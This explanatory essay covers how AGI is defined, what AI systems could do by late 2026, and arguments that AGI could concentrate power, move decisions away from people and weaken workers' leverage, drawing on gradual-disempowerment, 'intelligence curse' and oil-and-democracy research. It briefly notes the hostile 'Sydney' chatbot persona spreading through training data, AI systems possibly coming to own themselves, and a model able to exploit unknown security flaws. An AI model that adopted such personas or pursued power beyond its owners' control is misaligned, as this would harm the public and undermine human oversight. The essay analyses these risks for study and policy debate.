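# Could artificial general intelligence take power, decisions and work away from people? The arguments, their assumptions and the case for a distinct risk

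## What do AGI, power and human decision-making mean in these arguments?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do roughly the whole range of mental work people do, unlike older programs that could each do only one thing, such as play chess. Several companies are trying to build it, and the president of one believes his or her company has succeeded. Researchers who ask how AGI would affect everyone else tend to make three claims. First, power would concentrate, because whoever controlled the machines could get their way without other people's help. Second, decisions would move from people to machines, because the machines would decide faster, more cheaply and often better. Third, work would lose its meaning, because people would lose the purpose they draw from being needed.

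Each of these can hold even if AI systems never disobey. Aligned AI reliably does what the people who control it intend, and OpenAI, in *built for broad benefit*, uses the word in much this sense when it promises systems "aligned with human intent". Those intentions need not be good. An aligned system controlled by a dictator carries out the dictator's orders, and one that does a firm's accounts perfectly leaves the firm with no reason to employ accountants.

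These worries are older than the term AGI. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), argued that workers who competed with automatic machines would be competing with the equivalent of slave labour. He also thought the machines were dangerous mainly because some people might use them to control everyone else. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and disliked how readily people confided in it, argued that computers should not make certain judgments, such as a judge's, even if they can. He also argued that institutions already relied on programs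 nobody in them understood.

### Three definitions of AGI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Gubrud meant machines that could replace a person at almost any point in an industrial or military operation. The arguments about power still require something close to this, though most later definitions have moved away from it.

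OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system would act largely on its own and outperform people at most of what they earn money for. Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) objected to this definition in *Position*, the paper that introduced "Levels of AGI", because some signs of intelligence have no clear economic value, and because a machine able to do a job might never be used for it, for legal or social reasons. They were also unsure whether "work" includes physical work, but guessed that it does not, since OpenAI had closed its robotics division in 2021.

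Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by generality, the breadth of tasks a system can do, and performance, how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. "Emerging" AGI is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" AGI matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, "Expert" AGI the 90th, and "Exceptional" AGI the 99th. Superintelligence, the highest level, outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging" AGI and placed no system higher. They thought that most existing definitions of AGI fitted "Competent", while OpenAI's fitted "Exceptional". One person may therefore use "AGI" to mean a machine that matches the median skilled adult and another to mean one that matches the top 1%, so forecasts of AGI's arrival can refer to different levels of ability.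 The scheme also doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them make "most".

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score to replace such judgments. The score compares AI systems with the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It covers ten equally weighted areas of ability, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and vision, based on a long-established theory of human intelligence. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

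Under equal weights, that zero lowers a system's score by only ten points. Reynolds (2025) criticises this in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubting that a system that retains nothing between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent at all. A bigger gap for questions of power and work is that the scheme leaves out autonomous action, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. A system could therefore score 100% and still be no use for running a tax office. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that a score does not directly predict automation.

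### What AI can do in late 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can carry out professional tasks on a computer with little guidance, and they produce new mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is one example. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it can lay out a printed circuit board, format a legal contract and draft a tax return. OpenAI also judged that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human help. Its test results, collected in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), are very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In September OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to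 the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI says a stronger, unreleased model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it.

Astra passes one of the three definitions and fails another. It clears DeepMind's "Emerging" level easily, since ChatGPT had done so three years before, and on many tasks it is far above that. It fails OpenAI's charter if paid work includes nursing, cooking and building, because Astra works inside software. Leave physical work out and the case is closer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench is hard to square with outperforming people at most of what they do for money. (Benchmarks are not a fair sample of the economy, so this is weak evidence.)

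It is harder to say how Astra would do on Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* offers a hint. It describes a test of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between steps. In the second setup, at its highest effort setting, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. So the model learns new games very efficiently, but its performance still depends a good deal on what the surrounding software preserves.

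### Does AGI already exist?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, greeted Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which predates Astra, makes a better argument for their side. It defines a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It argues that people infer understanding in others from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, cited in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, dates AGI to the first large language models, on the grounds that they were already general, though barely articulate, and treats the level of skill as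 a separate question.

The doubters disagree among themselves. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects that an eight-year-old can still do trivial things that Astra cannot, while Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks the question can't be answered yet because no definition of AGI is stable enough to test against. Both spoke to Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the field, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI even though it had nearly beaten the organisation's test, because the test's games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed goals. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes the most extreme position, arguing that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems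 that mathematics cannot adequately model.

Others distrust the term AGI. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls it "a vague signifier" that helps technology executives raise money and escape accountability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term", while adding that AGI is "sort of" here.

Much of this dispute has little bearing on power or work. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to Chen and colleagues that a big enough look-up table could produce all the right answers with no intelligence. He may be right about minds, but a look-up table that did a tax inspector's job would replace the inspector just as a thinking machine would. Another commenter, Will Conner, raises the more relevant objection that general intelligence may require forming and pursuing goals.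 Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle which only answers questions can still be intelligent. That may be so, but an oracle needs people to ask the questions and act on the answers, and while it needs them they keep some control over what happens.

These arguments depend on whether machines can take people's places, so a fitting definition of AGI is an AI system, or a set of systems, that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as skilled people. The definition includes sets of systems because an employer deciding whether to keep its staff would not care whether one system or forty did the work. AGI Society rightly notes, however, that a proof found by one OpenAI model is not evidence of what a different model can do. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Astra's September results fall short of this definition of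 AGI, though by less than most people would have guessed a few years earlier.

### Power, and what it would mean to concentrate it

In 2026 Altman published new principles for OpenAI that put less weight on AGI than the company's 2018 charter did and more on who holds power, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The company now says it does not want power to end up with a few firms, governments or individuals. But "power" is about as hard to define as "AGI".

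Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber and treat power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Power has several sources. Economic power comes from owning what others cannot do without, such as the data centres that a country's banks and hospitals rely on. Political power comes from controlling the offices that make and enforce rules. Military power rests on force or the threat of it, and with AI that would include automated surveillance and policing. Informational power is control over what people know and believe, for example through censorship or the software that picks what they read.

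The mention of resistance distinguishes power from size. AI is already a concentrated industry. In early 2026, by Stead and Hobbs' figures, NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Those shares give the companies a strong bargaining position, but they do not show that the companies could get their way against a determined government or customers with alternatives.

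Stead and Hobbs call power concentration "extreme" only when AI has let one actor or a small group gain enough power to strip most people of any real say, and nobody can any longer contest or reverse the arrangement. A company that grew enormously rich from AI would not qualify if voters could still tax it or break it up, nor would a general who seized a capital with the help of AI but lost it within the year. They argue that the arrangement would last partly because rulers would stop depending on other people. Heads of state have always needed officers, officials and intelligence chiefs, any of whom might turn on them, but a ruler with loyal AI systems would need far fewer. Alignment gives no protection here, because the better the AI systems obey, the less the ruler needs anyone else.

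### Who decides when software recommends

People can also lose control of decisions without any other person gaining it. They can keep formal authority, the legal right to decide, while losing effective control, the practical ability to understand a decision, change it or refuse it.

Suppose an official rules on disability claims, and the office buys software that reads each file and recommends a ruling. At first the official reads the files too, and overturns perhaps one recommendation in ten. The software proves reliable, so the office hires fewer people and the caseload triples, leaving four minutes for each file. Anyone who rejects a recommendation must write a page explaining why, while anyone who accepts it need only sign. A few years later, the official still signs every ruling and still has the legal authority to decide, but can't tell claimants why their claims failed. The official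 has lost control of the decisions, even though the software may well be more accurate than the official ever was.

Morris and colleagues offer a scale for this sort of change, running from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to agent. They stress that greater ability makes the higher levels possible but not necessary. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also treats autonomy as separate from generality and intelligence. For the "expert" level, where the AI drives the work and a person gives guidance, the risks Morris and colleagues list include mass job loss and "societal-scale ennui". For the "agent" level, they list the concentration of power. They describe the level of autonomy as something designers and users choose. In the benefits office, however, the software went from consultant to something close to an expert because of the hiring budget and the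 four minutes, without anyone choosing it.

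## Would governments still serve people whose work they did not need?

A government needs officials to run its offices, workers whose wages it can tax and soldiers who will follow orders. Companies need staff, and have to pay them. Several writers on AGI believe that this need explains much of what governments and companies do for ordinary people, and that both would do less if machines could supply the same things. In steps, their argument runs:

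1. Rulers and business owners need large numbers of other people to work, pay taxes and fight.
2. People whom others need can hold something back. They can strike, emigrate, hide their income or refuse an order, so rulers and owners have to offer them something.
3. Much of what people get from institutions, including wages, schools and the vote, came out of this bargaining and still depends on it.
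4. AGI, together with capable robots, could do the work, generate the taxable income and operate the weapons.
5. Rulers and owners would then have no need to bargain with most people.
6. Institutions would therefore serve most people worse.

Governments would not necessarily stop serving people whose work they no longer needed. A prime minister who wants to win the next election needs the votes of people without jobs as much as anyone else's. To conclude that governments would stop, one must also assume that the other reasons for serving people are too weak on their own, or that they would weaken too once people lost the bargaining power their work gave them. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

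### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace people in them, without anyone seizing control. The paper applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think today's institutions are fairly well aligned in this sense, though they don't claim that those institutions are just.

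People keep institutions aligned with their interests in two ways. They do it explicitly when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also do it implicitly, because no institution can run without human workers and judgement. For instance, a minister who wants the police to fire on a crowd needs officers willing to do it, even where no law gives them the right to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy without it.

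In the economy, people's work gives them influence through wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour about 60%, a share that has stayed fairly steady for a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas wanted to be paid, and they can afford it because they do paid work too. If AI did the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Firms would hand work over to AI one decision at a time. A firm that insists on human approval for every purchase loses business to a faster rival. Firms can copy software at once, while a new accountant takes years to train, and they pay social contributions on staff but not on software. Young people might stop training for a job before machines could do it, which would speed up the switch.

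Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer through shares or state payments while their influence over what the economy produces shrinks towards zero. Economic growth would make this loss of influence hard to notice. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

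The state depends on people for its revenue, its security forces and its laws. Soldiers and police can turn on a ruler, as Stead and Hobbs also stress, so a government cannot antagonise them or their families too much. AI could replace them and also improve surveillance, so that the government detects a protest before it forms. Officials and judges now use discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted legislation, citizens might need another AI system to find out what the law required of them. Elections could continue throughout, with ministers asking AI which bills to pass and how to word them.

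The account of culture is more speculative. It treats ideas as somewhat like organisms that need human hosts to spread. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of them, which limits the damage. Machines that write, recommend and talk to one another might keep such an ideology going without human hosts. The paper's example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a model from a different company could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. This is a real case of a pattern persisting through machines, but a minor one, because people publicised the persona and the harm was small.

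Kulveit and colleagues argue that the ways people usually expect these systems to restrain each other, with the state regulating companies and public opinion restraining the state, can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both legislation and public attitudes. Remedies can also shift the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody starves, but citizens now depend on the government for their living while it no longer depends on them for revenue. If it also protects them from machine-made propaganda, it gains more control over what they read.

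Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might let this happen because each step benefits whoever takes it. A company saves money, a ministry clears its backlog and a lonely person gets a patient companion. A country that held back could fall behind its rivals, and the companies that gained most would have the most to spend on lobbying. By the time the loss was obvious, strikes and boycotts would be much less effective. Their proposals include measuring how many large decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome.

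The paper describes mechanisms but gives few measurements of their strength. Its claim that the process could end in human extinction also goes further than those mechanisms easily support. If AI systems do what their owners want, the people who own the businesses that outbid everyone else for land are not disempowered. For all of humanity to lose out, these owners must lose control too, either because competition forces them to delegate decisions they can no longer follow or because some AI systems come to own themselves. Kulveit and colleagues consider both possible, but the dependence argument is worrying even if neither happens.

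*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies another assumption, that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Progress might be interrupted, because people who were losing their incomes would still have votes for some time and might use them to stop the machines from spreading.

### The intelligence curse

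*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, and people can affect who holds power. Software companies once gave engineers free meals and did their laundry because engineers were scarce. Governments build schools and roads partly because educated people with good transport earn more and pay more tax. The "intelligence curse" is what follows when AI brings in the money instead and the incentive to invest in people disappears.

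A common answer is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching small children. Drago and Laine accept that parents would want human teachers, but ask who would pay for them if the children would never earn a taxable wage and the parents had lost theirs.

They compare this future to a rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. They expect AI to be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, but AI could do those jobs too. Oil also runs out, which gives a far-sighted ruler a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI doesn't run out and so gives no such reason.

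The comparison with oil is weaker for AI companies, because an oil field stays valuable for decades with little effort from its owner, while an AI company can lose its customers to a cheaper system within months. If competition pushed the price of machine work down to the cost of chips and electricity, AI developers might collect very little rent, though landowners and power companies would still collect theirs, as Drago and Laine expect. Cheap AI from many suppliers would still leave employers with no need for staff, so the dependence argument holds even if the comparison with oil fails.

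In the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of state revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. Personal income tax and social security contributions supply a little under half. Some of that falls on pensions and dividends, so taxes on work bring in perhaps 45 of every 100 euros.

Now suppose that wages vanish and corporate taxes have to fill the gap. They must raise 56.5 euros where they used to raise 11.5, nearly five times as much. But the income hasn't vanished with the wages. If workers used to receive 60% of national income, as in the United States, and owners now receive all of it, then the owners' income has grown two and a half times. Corporate tax at the old rate raises about 29 euros, and doubling the rate closes the gap. If the economy had meanwhile doubled in size, the old rate would be enough. (This assumes that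 the state can tax all income from capital like company profits, and that companies don't move their profits abroad. It also leaves out sales taxes, which bring in nearly a third of revenue and which people pay largely out of wages.)

So a state could probably afford to keep its services, but the people it had to keep happy would change. Well over half its revenue would come from companies. That share is between the roughly 30% of state revenue that Norway gets from oil and the roughly 75% that Saudi Arabia does. Finance ministers would worry a great deal about a few large companies leaving the country, and much less about how well teenagers were educated.

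### What oil does to democracy

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of whether governments treat their people worse when they don't need their money. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted how democratic a country was five years later. The study covered 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and scored each from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). Ross controlled for the country's earlier score, income per head, Muslim share of the population, long-standing OECD membership and the year.

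Oil predicted less democracy. A country that relied on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s would score about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of it. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its proceeds go mostly to private owners rather than the state.

Ross then tested why oil might weaken democracy. If the reason is that rulers with oil have no need to tax, adding taxation to the statistical model should shrink oil's apparent effect. It shrank by 17%. Adding military spending, to test whether oil pays for repression, shrank it by 6%. Both reductions are modest, and Ross called the tests of causes "suggestive, not conclusive". The tests are also hard to apply to AI, because the measure of taxation combines taxes on company profits with taxes on wages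 and sales. A state funded mainly by taxing AI companies would look like an ordinary tax-collecting state in these data, and the study can't show whether it would behave like one.

A deeper problem is that oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed this by comparing each country with its own past, using records going back to 1800. They found no sign that resource wealth made countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had either benefited or seen no effect. In a footnote to the 2001 article, Ross had already reported that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when countries were compared only with themselves.

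Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries provided no evidence about oil's effect on democracy, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced significant amounts of it, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalised their oil industries and kept the profits themselves. Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own data, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, and found a strong effect after that date. From then on, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They also pointed out that many of the 53 countries had become more democratic only as part of a worldwide trend, and more slowly than countries without oil. Lall re-analysed the data with a statistical method for filling in missing values and agreed with them.

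More evidence comes from countries whose oil is running down. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 producers whose output had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic than before. Many countries were becoming more democratic anyway, but these producers gained 9 percentage points relative to the general trend after 15 years, and the larger ones gained about 20. We would expect this from the dependence argument, since a government that loses its oil money has to rely on its people again. We would also expect it if falling revenue simply made rulers easier to overthrow.

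Together, the studies support a narrower claim than the one Drago and Laine need. *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a later review by Ross (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships is much thinner. The effect also appeared when governments gained control of the oil money, whereas AI profits go first to companies.

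### Norway, Oman and the Gulf

Norway is the standard exception. It found its main oil fields from 1969 onwards, remained a democracy and put the proceeds in a fund now worth more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or over 300,000 dollars for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that before the oil Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an effective civil service, little corruption, working courts and a press that kept watch on all of them. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

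The 2001 figures show the same pattern. In Ross's model, a new oil field worth 10 billion dollars a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head is 800 dollars, but by only 0.16 if it is 8,000. Oil had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain and the United States.

That is somewhat encouraging for rich democracies. Norway's government needs its people less than it would without oil, but oil provides under a third of the state's revenue, and much of the rest comes from taxing people who work. No democracy has yet faced the situation the dependence argument describes, where the government doesn't need its people at all.

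Oil-rich dictatorships have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, a little over 8,000 dollars, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 per thousand to only 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Drago and Laine draw this comparison from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

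If they are right, Omanis gained more from their government's fear than from its need for their labour. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring, because a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear.

Kuwait and Qatar complicate the argument further. Foreign workers do most of the private-sector work there, while many citizens have comfortable government jobs and pay no income tax. The citizens have little say over who rules them, but they live well. The migrants, whose labour these economies depend on, have far fewer rights and can face deportation if they make trouble. Slavery was a more extreme case of needed workers having few rights. Being needed gives people leverage only if they are free to stop working. People can also do well without being needed if the state regards them as its own people.

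### Strikes, armies and the vote

The dependence argument also includes the historical claim that ordinary people got the vote because rulers needed something from them. Kulveit and colleagues rely here on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the taxes and soldiers they needed to fight wars.

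The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued instead, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), that nineteenth-century elites gave people the vote to prevent revolution. The poor could threaten an uprising only now and then, when a bad harvest or another crisis brought them together. The elite could promise them higher spending, but everyone knew it might break the promise once the threat had passed. The vote made the promise believable because it let the poor set taxes and spending in quieter years too. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this account well. It followed serious riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said openly that he wanted to avert a revolution.

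This theory gives some support to both sides. The power it describes comes from the ability to riot, which people without jobs still have, so AGI would threaten it mainly by changing policing. On this account, the whole purpose of the vote was to protect people once they had lost that power, which is what they would need it to do after AGI. But Acemoglu and Robinson argued in later work that elites sometimes end democracy by coup when it costs them too much, so the protection has limits.

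People have sometimes won the vote partly because governments needed their work or military service. In 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike, and within days parliament gave the vote to all adult men, though men with property or education got extra votes. About 40% of British men could not vote in 1914. In 1918, after millions had served in the war, parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. In the United States, 18-year-olds gained the vote in 1971, and a main argument for the change was that they were being drafted to fight in Vietnam.

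Many cases don't fit the claim that states serve people because they depend on them. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war or a general strike. Switzerland relied on a citizen army for generations but kept women from voting in national elections until 1971. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history, and its citizens had no real choice at elections. Schooling is also a doubtful example. Kulveit and colleagues include Agustina Paglayan's research on the origins of public schools among their evidence for the claim, but Paglayan (2022) found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach children obedience.

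The end of conscription provides a partial test. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Both governments came to need far fewer young men as soldiers, and neither took away anyone's vote. Either the right to vote had not depended on the need for soldiers, or the need for workers and taxpayers was enough to preserve it. We can't tell from history which explanation is right, because no government has yet stopped needing soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at once.

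### People the economy already does without

The most familiar objection to this argument is that governments already support pensioners. Retired people do no paid work and nobody expects them to fight, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich countries, and a politician who proposes to cut them usually loses support. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and that seems to be enough to protect their pensions.

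Defenders of the dependence argument can reply that pensioners live in a society that still runs on work. Younger people support pensions because they expect to claim one, and because they would often have to support their parents themselves otherwise. Many pensioners paid contributions for forty years and can say they earned the money. If everyone were in the pensioners' position, they would have no working majority on their side that could strike. The reply has some force, but it doesn't explain why a government would find pensioners easier to ignore if they made up the whole electorate.

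People with severe disabilities are a harder case for the dependence argument. Some will never work, so governments can't be funding their care as an investment in future taxpayers. Many also have little voting power. Rich democracies look after them anyway, imperfectly and at considerable expense. They do so partly because these people have relatives who work and vote, but also, it seems, because most people think it would be wrong not to. The dependence argument largely leaves out this kind of moral conviction. Its defenders could reply that supporting a small group costs each taxpayer little, and that nobody knows how compassionate people would be if almost everyone needed support. That depends a good deal on who would be paying, and after AGI it might be a small number of owners who could afford to give a great deal.

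### Courts and elections

A related objection is that courts and elections constrain governments whether or not the state needs its citizens' work. A constitution remains in force even if citizens stop paying income tax. Drago and Laine partly concede this by counting votes among the reasons powerful people care about everyone else. AGI doesn't remove that reason in a working democracy, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

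Kulveit and colleagues answer that voting depends on voters having information, which may increasingly come from AI systems, and on representatives understanding the laws they pass. A government that rolls back a civil liberty now risks strikes, lost revenue and unrest, but it would face fewer of those risks if it needed nobody's work. On this view, elections would continue, but governments would take less and less account of the results.

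Norway's experience and the end of conscription count against a rapid decline of that kind in well-established democracies. The prediction is more plausible for autocracies, where people never had the vote to protect them and where the evidence from oil is clearest. In a democracy, someone would also have to undermine the system by ignoring a court or postponing an election, and the danger then begins to look like a deliberate seizure of power.

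The courts' power would then depend on enforcement. A ruling against the government takes effect because officials and police officers carry it out, including some who would rather not. If machines did those jobs, the ruling would take effect only if the machines followed the court's orders over the minister's. A legislature could require this by law before any police force bought the machines, while there were still human officers to enforce the law.

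## Who would receive the income if machines did most of the work?

A government could pay for its services by taxing capital even if wages disappeared, but it is far from certain that they would. Machines have already taken over most of the work people did in 1800, and wages in rich countries have risen many times over since.

Economists give two main reasons for this. The first is that a machine that does part of a job can make the rest of the job more valuable. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines reduced the number of tellers needed at the average urban bank branch in the United States from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them, and the remaining tellers spent more time advising customers and selling loans. Teller jobs declined only later, when customers began banking on their phones instead of at branches.

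The other reason is that new kinds of work appear. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

Both reasons depend on people still being better than machines at something. A cash machine couldn't arrange a mortgage, and the first office computers needed programmers. A machine that could do every task could also arrange mortgages and take on each new kind of work as soon as anyone thought of it.

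### Labour's share and the level of wages

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily machines replace workers, based on how far firms change their mix of the two when one becomes more expensive. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms use 20% more equipment per worker in response, σ is about 2. When σ is below 1, machines and workers are mostly useful together. A bus company with ten drivers gets little from an eleventh bus, and a company with too many buses will pay a lot for drivers. When σ is above 1, extra machines stay useful even without workers to use them.

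In the standard model, σ determines how national income divides between the owners of capital and workers:

capital's share ÷ labour's share = (a / (1 − a)) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and a is a constant that sets the starting division of income between them. Suppose labour starts with 60% of income, roughly its share in the United States, and capital per worker then grows tenfold while technology stays the same.

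| σ | Labour's share afterwards | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 73% | 2.2 times as high | 2.6 times as high |
| 1.5 | 41% | 3.1 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| Perfect substitutes (σ infinite) | 13% | 4.6 times as high | unchanged |

Labour's share of income can fall while wages rise. At σ = 1.5, labour loses almost a third of its share, yet the average worker can buy twice as much as before, while owners' income grows more than fourfold. Even if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the worker in this example is no poorer in absolute terms, but is much poorer than the people who own machines.

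In this model, adding more machines of the same kind never lowers the average wage, but wages fall when machines become able to do new tasks. A translator who earned 300 euros a day because no machine could translate well will earn much less once a machine can do the same work for 10 euros.

Most estimates put σ below 1. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also note that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour is what firms are short of. But all those estimates are for machines that needed people to run them, so we can't infer from them what σ would be for machines that don't.

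### Models of full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate the simplest first. Displaced workers move into the harder tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. Saving also pays for more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and pushes wages up. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to what people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse to the cost of using a machine for the same work. Wages may also fall before then if automation outpaces saving. Korinek and Suh define AGI as able to do every task people can do, so in their model it can do physical work too.

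Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that with enough computing power AI can do any task, controlling robots where necessary, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Bottleneck work probably includes producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges. An economy can't grow a hundredfold with a fixed number of farmers, so machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

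In this economy, people can still earn money, but never more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If the computing power needed to keep a shop's books costs 40 euros a day, the shop won't pay a bookkeeper 50. It might well pay 39, since computing power is scarce and has other uses. As the number of computers grows, the economy grows but the value of human work stays capped, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

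That fall could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, the world would need 80,000 times its current computing power before machines matched what people contribute. Better algorithms could make that number far smaller, and for many office tasks they probably already have. Restrepo's long-run estimate of available computing power, 10^54 operations a second, would make the human contribution negligible even without better algorithms.

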